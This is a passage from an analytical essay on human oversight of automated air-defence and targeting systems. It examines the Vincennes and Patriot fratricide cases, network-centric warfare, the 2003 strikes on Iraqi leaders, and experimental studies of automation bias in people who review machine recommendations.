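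The case is close to a direct test of the time assumption. Crowe praised the Aegis radar because its long range gives operators time "to make considered judgments". Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, including more than a minute he gained by not firing when it was 20 miles away. He gave most of his attention to the gunboats. The big screen could not show altitude, and the adviser who could have read it on his own display was also handling radio reports to headquarters.

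Nobody on the ship was held responsible. Ronald Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty recommended no punishment, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, which the secretary of defence withdrew on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times reported the outcome under the headline *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers had the authority to refuse to fire and held the firing key, but he depended on a report he had no time to check.

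### The Patriot losses of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, the computer itself was wrong. Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general task of shooting at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both crew members died. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, according to The Register's (2004) account of the summary.

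The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer had classified a Tornado fighter-bomber as an anti-radiation missile. The computer classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered an identification request. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have, according to a copy of its findings on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. Broad criteria make it less likely that a real missile gets through, but more likely that friendly aircraft are classified as missiles.

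The Tornado did not answer the identification request. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that its identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The Patriot battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning it lacked full communications with other units, so nobody outside could easily tell its crew that a British aircraft was coming in to land.

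The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. The time assumption fails here in an unusual way, because the crew had some time to think but had been trained not to use it. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

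After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In theory, this turned a veto mode back into something like an approval mode. In April a Patriot unit's computer misclassified electromagnetic interference as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire automatically. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor, a new type that finds its target with its own seeker, hit a US Navy F/A-18. This killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

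An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and suspects that the crew never knew for certain what they had hit. His account is the most detailed available, though he had warned the Army for years. Even so, the sequence he describes doesn't depend on anyone being careless, because one switch had two meanings and the officer had only one of them in mind.

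The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both losses and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It blamed three main weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a single picture of the sky. And Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". That procedure suited a massive missile attack but was poorly suited to this war.

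The board's figures show why the mismatch was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 targets its crews engaged, by Hawley's count. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate makes friendly aircraft a large share of the targets the system identifies. An operator who knew only that the computer was almost always right about aircraft would have trusted a missile alert far too much.

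### Why attention fails and what training can do

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley studied the question for the Army Research Laboratory.

He argues that watching an uneventful screen takes constant mental effort, which people can't sustain for long. Each quiet shift makes this worse because checking seems less necessary. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose their feel for it. When something odd does happen, they notice it late and must spend part of the minute they have working out what the system has been doing.

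By a rough calculation, a Patriot crew would rarely encounter a fatal error. If 60 units had watched the sky around the clock for 30 days, they would have accumulated 43,200 hours. Two fatal errors in that time is one per 21,600 hours, so a single crew would have to stay on duty without a break for almost two and a half years, on average, to encounter one. The crew would probably see other false alarms that nobody fired at, but it couldn't learn what a fatal error looks like from ordinary duty alone.

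This account of vigilance explains the losses of 2003 less well than Vane's phrase suggests. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol and acted on it promptly, and the officer in the F/A-18 case reacted to an alert. But they had no reason to doubt the computer and no clear idea of what it would do next, and Hawley puts at least as much weight on these failings as on boredom.

He wants the Army to teach crews that the system makes mistakes, and to let them learn from experience when to trust it. They should practise on difficult and ambiguous cases instead of "rote drills", the Army board's term for the old training, and stay in the job long enough to become experts. He would also test new designs with experienced operators early enough for engineers to change them. The Army has done some of this. It added checks to its firing decisions and now teaches trainees to question a classification.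 But it did not lengthen training by much, and crews still leave the job too soon. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that it is unreasonable to expect such supervision to be reliable. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are the hardest to simulate. Better training would raise d, the chance that a person catches an error, but not bring it close to 1.

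### Opposite errors

The crew of the Vincennes misread largely correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted data that was wrong. The obvious lesson from the Vincennes is to rely more on the computer, and from the Patriot cases to rely on it less. To know which lesson applies, an operator has to know whether the computer's data is correct, and in the minute available they usually have no independent way to check.

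Automation bias explains only the Patriot cases. On the Vincennes, people believed each other over the machine, although badly designed equipment helped start the error, as the stray military code shows. Experiments on people who review machine recommendations mostly study the kind of failure seen in the Patriot cases, so they leave out part of what can go wrong in a control room.

The airliner also looked hostile because it did not answer the radio, and the Tornado because its transponder was silent. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. This rule is hard to meet in a crowded sky, since equipment breaks and pilots listen to other channels. The correction assumption holds only if there is evidence that could lead an operator to refuse. On the Vincennes, that evidence was the airliner's rising altitude, shown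 on a small display that too few people read. The Patriot crew would have had to wait for such evidence.

### Whether air defence made minimal control normal

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defence had already set a much lower standard before those talks began. They catalogued 28 systems and studied several disasters, including Flight 655 and the Patriot losses. They conclude that as armed forces handed more tasks to machines, operators were left with roles that were both minimal and impossibly complex. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and each time they accept such a role as normal, they strengthen an unspoken norm about how little a person needs to do.

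They propose that an operator has meaningful control only with a working knowledge of how the system picks targets, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the system's conclusions. These conditions help distinguish the cases. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready lacked a working knowledge of the system, while Rogers lacked enough understanding of the situation. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little chance to question the system's conclusions, because they had only a minute and poor communications, and had been trained to trust the software.

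Bode and Watts have good evidence for their claims about the quality of control in these incidents. Their claim about a norm is harder to test because, by their own account, nobody stated it openly. Hawley offers some support from inside the system. He writes that for about 20 years American rules required "positive human control" over such weapons without ever defining it clearly, and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

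The reaction to the 2003 losses is partly evidence against the idea that people had quietly accepted minimal human control. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. Bode and Watts acknowledge that operating practices changed, but say that nobody reconsidered whether to keep adding automation, which seems fair. Still, the practice did not necessarily influence the talks just because it came before them, and a study of disasters is better at showing what went wrong than at tracing how diplomats formed their views.

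Defenders of these systems reply that the systems work within narrow limits and save lives. The US directive on autonomy in weapons allows operator-supervised defences of this sort, and Bode and Watts accept that armed forces use them in controlled settings. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that a large missile attack would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. Under the Air Force's restriction, asking permission for every launch took too long against ballistic missiles, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

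The argument about saving lives is convincing, although nobody can say how many people the nine missiles would have killed. The argument about narrow limits is weaker, because air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters in 1988 and the sky over Iraq in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft. Patriot adopted Safeguard's logic without Safeguard's narrow setting, and the Army's instructions to trust the machine obscured that difference.

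One possible compromise is to reserve automatic fire for ballistic missiles and require a second source of identification before shooting at anything that might be an aircraft. This could well have saved the Tornado's crew, but not White, because the computer that launched the interceptor had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

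## Network-centric warfare and the strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003

Before the Patriot losses, American planners had a doctrine meant to provide the single shared picture that the Defense Science Board found missing. Network-centric warfare, which took shape in the late 1990s, holds that a force will understand the battle better, decide faster and win if its sensors, commanders and weapons all draw on one network. The doctrine faced a harder test in the same war, when American aircraft tried to kill Iraq's leaders, who were hiding among civilians and were more difficult to locate than the Patriot crews' targets.

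### From tank columns to a theory of war

During the Cold War, NATO expected a Soviet attack in Europe to come in waves, with fresh tank divisions driving up behind the front. In the late 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Assault Breaker to stop those divisions before they reached the front. An airborne radar would find the columns and guide missiles towards them, and each missile would release small homing munitions over the tanks. Soviet theorists took the threat seriously and wrote about a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors, a command post and long-range weapons work as one system and strike within minutes. Both sides had tank divisions in mind as the target, and these suit such a system because a division on the move is large, metallic and hard to mistake for anything else.

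*Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) applied similar thinking to war in general. The article, co-written by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, set out the US Navy's version of the idea. Hammes, a Marine colonel, pointed out in a reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, that much of its evidence came from studies of business. In 1999, Alberts, Garstka and Stein gave a fuller account in a book from a Pentagon research programme, also titled *Network Centric Warfare*. They defined the doctrine as a way to increase combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters", but wrote that nobody was yet an expert on it and that for the time being it was "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality".

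### Shared awareness, faster command, victory

According to the doctrine of network-centric warfare, networking gives a force shared awareness, shared awareness makes command faster, and faster command brings victory. Each step also depends on a mostly unstated assumption about human judgement.

The case for shared awareness is easiest to see in air combat. Suppose a fighter's missiles reach 60 kilometres but its crew can identify another aircraft only within 30 (both figures are invented). The crew can use only half the missiles' range and, because area grows with the square of distance, only a quarter of the area the missiles cover. If a radar aircraft sends them the identification over a data link, they can use the whole area. Alberts and colleagues make this argument with overlapping circles and support it with an Air Force trial in which F-15 fighters with data links more than doubled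 their kill ratio.

The trial is decent evidence for air combat, where much of the difficulty lies in combining what different crews can already see. Alberts and colleagues generalise from cases like this. They attribute much of the "fog of war" to a force's inability to assemble what its members collectively know, and they suggest that better sharing could prevent mistakes such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. This assumes that somebody in the force knows the truth and that the others will recognise it when it reaches them. American target databases still had the embassy at an old address. Many Western diplomats knew where it had moved, so a network might have helped if one of them had seen the proposed target and thought to question it, but otherwise it would have spread the wrong address to more people.

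Their own book describes an awkward example, a 1978 exercise called Beacon South in which Australian F-111 bombers got through the defences of an American naval group. Navy F-14 crews had the bombers on their radars, but a controller on a ship directed the fighters away, towards targets that did not exist. The Navy then changed its rules so that F-14 crews could engage on their own judgement unless a commander stopped them. It called this "command by negation". The arrangement is the same as veto mode, with the aircrew in the machine's place.

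Alberts and colleagues rightly use the story to show that a force must change its habits to benefit from better information. But the crews knew the controller was wrong because they had their own radar. If everyone works from the same merged picture, fewer people have an independent view to compare it with. The shared label on the big screen of the Vincennes caused harm in much the same way.

The book links awareness to speed by defining speed of command broadly, as the time it takes to understand a situation, identify and assess the options, choose one and turn it into orders. Its main example comes from the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, when the commander of the US Seventh Fleet used e-mail, graphics and video conferences to cut planning for two carrier groups from days to hours. The time saved came from moving information between professional planners, and nobody had to identify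 a target in that time.

The network would also let commanders issue shorter orders. Subordinates who can see the whole situation and know what their commander wants could coordinate among themselves, which Alberts and colleagues call self-synchronisation. One commander could then direct more people, which is the capacity assumption applied to generals rather than console operators. Alberts and colleagues want to raise the usual rule of thumb of five subordinates, give or take two, because every extra layer of management slows information down.

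They also say that senior commanders will have more time to monitor and look ahead, even though the whole operation runs faster. This is the time assumption in almost pure form. It is partly right, because commanders free up time by handing decisions down, but the lieutenants who must now make those decisions gain none. Elsewhere in the book, they write that speed in many activities is now limited by decision-making, "by the firings of neurons, by the speed of thought", which would make human decision-making the next thing to speed up.

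Victory is supposed to come from what the doctrine calls lockout, in which the faster side removes the enemy's options one after another until none of those left can achieve the enemy's aims. The idea came from business, where VHS video recorders gained such a lead over the rival Betamax format that Betamax could not recover. Alberts and colleagues admit that lockout in war was an unproven hypothesis. Hammes summarises the 1998 article as predicting enemies so overmatched that they would have no choice but to submit, and he objected to the comparison with business in the title of his reply. A company that loses its market usually closes, but after Iraq's army collapsed within weeks in 2003, other Iraqis went on fighting American troops for years.

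Even if speed does win, it only helps a side that is right about what it is doing. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge critics' warning that a force might move so fast that it would end up reacting to itself. They reply that the network offers a chance to go faster when this is useful and "does not force us to do so when it is not". This is reasonable in principle, but it relies on someone under pressure recognising when to slow down, and on an organisation that has taught them they may. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, but they had learned in training to engage early.

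### What Adams and Cummings thought the doctrine left out

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer who had specialised in military intelligence, wrote in *The Real Military Revolution* (2000) that digital technology was producing a revolution in warfare, though not the one its architects had in mind. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), he expected weapons to become so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct the battle. In an extract that I. M. Esperto posted on a pilots' forum, Adams says that weapons and other systems already in development would function "increasingly without meaningful human intervention".

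Alberts and colleagues had denied this. They wrote that the doctrine did not mean letting the network run the battle, or even leaning more heavily on automation, though they saw a place for automated tools. But they largely agreed with Adams about what was coming, and they too wanted very large numbers of sensors and weapons, fewer layers of command and a faster tempo. Together, these changes would require somebody or something to sift far more information in less time with fewer staff, and it is hard to see what would do that except automation. Adams seems to have followed the doctrine's logic further than they did. Simonetti and Tripodi later described a similar prospect under the name "hyperwar", in which human decisions might almost disappear from Boyd's cycle.

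Adams's prediction, however, fits the 2003 strikes on Iraq's leaders poorly. People took part throughout, and the strikes still went wrong. The critique by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, fits better because it concerns what people can do while they are still formally in charge.

Cummings and colleagues list ten human problems that could spoil network-centric operations. Operators may receive too much information. Designers have to choose how much to automate and whether the automation should adjust to the operator's workload. Teams whose members are far apart have to make decisions in complex situations, despite their biases and limited attention. Operators may trust the machine too much or too little, someone has to supervise them, and it has to be clear who is accountable. In 2001 the Pentagon named its poor understanding of such issues as one of the main barriers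 to the doctrine.

Their discussion of overload begins with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but no instrument showed this to the operators. They soon received hundreds of alarms and warnings, and coped by concentrating on a few explanations, all wrong, and ignoring readings that did not fit. More data made the accident harder to understand, because the one fact they needed was missing and the rest took up their attention.

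Both sides cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's usefulness grows with the square of the number of its users. A network of 10 users has 45 possible pairs and one of 20 has 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. Alberts and colleagues see this as potential combat power, but warn that connecting everyone and hoping for the best could make things worse. Cummings and colleagues look at the person at one end of those connections, who can't read four times as fast. They found that performance dropped with 16 missiles. In air traffic control, performance also fell beyond 16 aircraft, even though the aircraft largely flew themselves.

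They also question whether anyone can show that "awareness" has improved. Researchers usually divide it into three levels, which are noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. A network mainly supplies information for the first level. Tests that interrupt people to ask what they know may disturb their work, while asking people to rate their own awareness reveals more about how aware they think they are than how aware they are. Researchers also dispute how closely awareness is related to performance. The doctrine's advocates therefore could not measure awareness well, although the doctrine relies on it to connect the network to victory.

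Software summaries save overloaded operators time by removing detail, but operators who want to check a summary need some of that detail back. Cummings and colleagues tested two displays with military personnel who had to assign missiles to missions. One gave them the detailed data with simple filtering, and they found the work excessive. The other showed a graphic and used a search program to narrow down the choices, and they found that it left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. This result is preliminary, and better displays may well exist.

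### Nineteen minutes in Afghanistan

The doctrine promised most against fleeting targets. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes how such a strike might work. Marines ashore meet a moving enemy force and call for help. A weapon already in flight towards something else receives the new target's coordinates, followed by updates every few seconds until it hits. The council asks three engineering questions about this: how the system would match the Marines' report to radar tracks, how it would send the updates by satellite, and, "most critically", how all this could happen within seconds. Approval to shoot appears in a list of required capabilities, where the weapons-control function supplies "authority to fire" along with a ranked list of targets and their latest positions.

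The same study shows how better information can lead commanders to let pilots shoot sooner. Fighter pilots often had to fly well inside the range of their missiles because the rules of engagement required them to identify the target. The council thought that merging data from many sensors with airlines' flight plans could allow commanders to relax the rules and pilots to fire from as far away as possible. That may work on most days, but flight schedules can be misleading when a plane is late, as Flight 655 was by 27 minutes when the identification supervisor on the Vincennes looked it up in a timetable.

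A strike in Afghanistan soon showed that a quick chain could work well. Taliban troops and tanks had gathered on a ridge in view of an American forward air controller, who measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the command centre. The centre passed them to a B-52 bomber above the clouds. The bombs hit 19 minutes after the process began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002).

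The magazine gives three reasons for the speed. The target was clearly visible, the controller was close enough to identify it, and the ridge lay in an area where he already had authority to approve strikes on certain targets, including tanks. The bomber crew needed the data link to bomb through cloud, but the human judgement was easy and unhurried, and the controller made most of it by eye before anything was sent over the network. The ambiguous cases were slower, and the magazine notes that decisions take longer when the data is unclear.

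In the Kosovo war, where more than a dozen governments could vote on targets, approving a fixed target had taken an average of 14 days. In Afghanistan, where by the Pentagon's count 90% of targets were mobile or newly discovered, newspapers reported that slow approvals might have let Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders escape. General Jumper, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, was still pressing for a chain of 10 minutes or less. He complained that intelligence staff were not treating their work as time-critical, because they collected first, then analysed, then reported.

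Jumper planned for aircraft, satellites and databases to exchange data directly, and for an automated operations centre to display the result. The magazine expected this to go "a long way toward resolving ambiguities" about where and what a target was. This was the accuracy assumption again, and it had not yet been tested on targets hidden from observers on a ridge.

### Al-Mansour and about 50 other places

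On 7 April 2003 American intelligence officers believed that Saddam Hussein was in a building in al-Mansour, a well-off district of Baghdad. The crew of a B-1 bomber already in the air received the coordinates and dropped four large satellite-guided bombs about 12 minutes later. The bombs hit where the crew had aimed them, but Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the strike on the ground, estimated that it had killed 18 civilians.

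In *Off Target*, its December 2003 report on the war, Human Rights Watch counted about 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that they had killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. It put much of the blame on the way planners found their targets. They relied heavily on intercepted satellite phone calls, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, and often had too little other intelligence to confirm who was there.

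A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about 31,400 square metres, or more than four football pitches, and in a city it can contain dozens of homes. The bomb usually lands within a few metres of the point its crew has entered, so somebody in the chain has to choose a single point within the circle. The resulting coordinates look just as exact as those from a laser range finder, and the bomber crew cannot tell from them how much guesswork was involved. Tracking a phone also locates only the phone, which a bodyguard or a cousin may be holding.

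It may help to split the chance of success into parts:

chance of success = a × b × c × h.

Here a is the chance that the leader is in the area at all, b the chance that planners choose the right building within it, c the chance that he is still there when the bombs land, and h the chance that the bombs hit the building. Speeding up the chain improves only c. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 30%, b is 20% and h is 95%, and that a leader stays put long enough 60% of the time if the strike takes an hour and 90% of the time if it takes 12 minutes. The slow strike then succeeds 3.4% of the time and the fast one 5.1%. If planners instead used the hour to double their chance of choosing the right building, the slow strike would succeed 6.8% of the time. An instant strike with a perfect bomb would succeed only 6% of the time, because a and b would be unchanged.

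The real values are unknown, but all 50 strikes failed. If each had an independent 6% chance of success, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the true success rate was probably below 6%. The strikes weren't fully independent, since they shared the same method and sometimes the same target, but this is another reason to suspect the method. Bad luck with departing motorcades is an unconvincing explanation for so many failures.

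It remains unclear whether Hussein had left al-Mansour shortly before the bombs fell or had never been there. This matters for the doctrine because a faster chain might have killed him if he had just left, but would only have destroyed the wrong building sooner if he was never there. An empty building, or one full of other people, doesn't show which happened, much as an empty stretch of the Ho Chi Minh Trail didn't show whether trucks had been there.

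A defender of the strikes could say that even a small chance of killing Hussein was worth taking, because his death might have shortened the war and saved many lives. Taking time to check also risked losing the target, since the leaders knew that staying in one place was dangerous. This argument is stronger for the first few attempts than for the fortieth. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and the expected advantage ought to shrink as failures accumulate. But this requires someone to find out quickly that the strikes have failed and tell the people who approve the next one, and faster attacks leave less time to do so.

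The case bears on four of the five assumptions. The network showed a position and a name, but it located the phone correctly more often than the person. Planners treated the minutes saved as a better chance of catching the leader, not as time to corroborate the report. The bomber crew could refuse to strike, but they could not see from their altitude who was in the building, so they had no more basis for refusing than the fighter crews over Laos. They could answer for hitting the right coordinates, but the decision that mattered was made by whoever had concluded that Saddam Hussein was there.

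None of this seems to have shaken the doctrine's backers. In January 2005 Cebrowski, by then director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, wrote the foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. He called recent progress, "evident in Afghanistan, Iraq, and elsewhere", most encouraging. He was writing about the armed forces in general, and the quick advance on Baghdad gave him some grounds for encouragement. But the doctrine promised that better information would bring victory, so its backers needed to take account of failures of information at least as much as successes.

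### Any sensor, any shooter

The term "network-centric warfare" went out of fashion, but the programme continued. Its main American successor is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. It is now called CJADC2, with "combined" added to include allies. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 study from the British defence institute RUSI, says that linking any sensor, decider and weapon remains "more a guiding vision than an operational reality", despite progress in Ukraine and the war with Iran.

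The US Army contributed a much-repeated figure to this effort, saying that it had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds in Project Convergence, a 2020 exercise in the Arizona desert. The figure covers the time from a detection to a firing instruction at a weapon. It doesn't include the flight of the shell or any later check on what the shell hit. The exercise also took place on a test range where the Army had placed the targets itself, so in the formula above, a and b were close to 100% before the timing began. Twenty seconds is an impressive time for moving and processing data, but it is very little guide to how long a person would need to find out whether the object on the screen is the right target.

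European plans now aim for volume as well as speed. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, promises to raise targeting capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers". In the RUSI study, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. An army could staff that, so the number of targets doesn't by itself rule out careful review. But if capacity grows tenfold and the staff doesn't grow, the time per target falls from ten minutes to one. The plan works only if the capacity assumption holds, and nobody has shown that it does.

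Britain's version is the Digital Targeting Web. Many policymakers describe it as a way to finally carry out Network Enabled Capability, the British counterpart of network-centric warfare. One senior policymaker told Tollast and colleagues that current targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from policy in recent decades. Wired-Gov's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) also traces the web to that drive of more than two decades ago, and criticises a "dearth of outcome metrics". If that criticism is right, planners could repeat the mistake of counting strikes instead of finding out what the strikes achieved.

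One principle of the team behind the web is "automation by default, human by exception". Another is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think the second principle is wrong about what safeguards are for. They argue that checks cannot speed up targeting because they are extra steps and take time.

They may be slightly too strict here. The controller in Afghanistan was fast partly because someone had settled in advance what he could approve and where. Doing legal work beforehand does save time in the chain, and it works well for general questions, such as whether tanks on that ridge are a lawful target. But it can't establish whether Saddam Hussein is in a particular house this afternoon, which is what planners needed to know in 2003. Nor could it have shown how little they knew about the building.

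Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues, for their RUSI study, that rigorous safeguards were a luxury because the likely enemy would not observe any. This objection carries some weight against checks that only slow a force down, but much less against checking whether the target is real. Tollast and colleagues expect an enemy such as Russia to send out false radio and radar signals, which would waste munitions and reconnaissance flights whether or not the army being deceived cared about the law. The 2003 strikes on absent Iraqi leaders killed civilians and brought no military benefit.

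The study also describes a chain with no person in it. A satellite detects a possible target, a drone with enough computing power on board goes to look, and the drone sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, all within seconds. Tollast and colleagues expect that many decisions will still need people for now, because a signal alone often cannot justify a strike. They also expect a large war to push those decisions down to junior commanders, some of whom will make serious mistakes. They write that ministers will have to get used to bearing the political consequences "for actions outside their control", a position that abandons the responsibility assumption.

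## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Plans to raise targeting capacity tenfold with the same staff depend on the capacity and correction assumptions. Psychologists and engineers have tested how well people review machine recommendations since at least the 1990s. They have an advantage over accident investigators because they can choose which recommendations will be wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

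Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the early tests, with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid as well as the instruments, and half had the instruments alone. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable. Those with the aid could therefore check it against the instruments, so any extra mistakes they made could not come from missing information. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the result as unquestioning reliance on the aid.

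### One operator and sixteen missiles

Mary Cummings's experiments simulated Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight to a new target. The screen she describes had a map on the right showing every missile and target, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. Participants used the left side for messages and retargeting missiles.

Participants in a study by Cummings and colleagues supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at once. New targets arrived every four minutes at the low tempo and every two minutes at the high one, and there were 13 or 14 results for each combination. Performance dropped at 16 missiles at both tempos, and so did awareness of the situation. If the rate of decisions had been the only problem, the drop should not have appeared at the low tempo. The number of missiles to watch seems to have been a burden in itself, which an army would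 miss if it set staffing levels by decisions per hour. The groups were small, though, and supervising missiles in flight is a different job from checking strike proposals.

In a test of an early retargeting aid, more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and the results suggested a risk of automation bias. In a related experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people turned to the computer significantly more often under time pressure, when they had the least time to check its answers.

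Cummings and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 1995 crash of American Airlines flight 965. The crew was running very late for Cali, Colombia, and had accepted an unfamiliar approach. The captain typed the first letter of a waypoint's name and took the computer's first suggestion, a waypoint 132 miles away. The crew realised something was wrong but not what, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all but four people on board. Someone who reviews a ranked list of targets is in a similar position, since the top entry is the easiest to accept.

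Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a decision aid could weaken its user's sense of moral agency, and accountability with it, but does not measure this effect. If the argument is right, the responsibility assumption could fail even when the software is fairly accurate.

### A survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people follow advice on a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep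 or change their answer.

The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some participants read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn also randomized whether the advice was correct. A control group received no advice in a given round and could not change its answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched also varied with their knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored by combining familiarity, experience and a short quiz. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding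 of it. On this reading, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge can tell when to check it.

The numbers only partly support this, because switching does not always mean over-reliance. The 25% includes people who rightly took good advice, and the drop to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people refused good advice as well as bad. Very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

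People may also follow advice simply because they cannot do the task themselves. The average participant correctly identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone with that score would be sensible to listen to almost any adviser. Participants switched answers slightly less often if they had done well in practice, and about 3.5 percentage points more often when an AI advised them in the harder rounds.

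### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny bonus on their course marks. The comparison group was 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

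Suppose a cadet uses a guide to three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) to identify an aircraft as friendly, then reads that an AI has identified it as an enemy. If the aircraft is friendly and the cadet changes the answer to "enemy", Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias. If it is an enemy and the cadet sticks to "friendly", they count it as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good reason to rely on it. They analysed only the five easier rounds because the survey completely hid one feature in the harder ones, so nobody could verify the advice.

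| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
| Counted as refusing right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

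The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The adjustment accounts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. On either measure, cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

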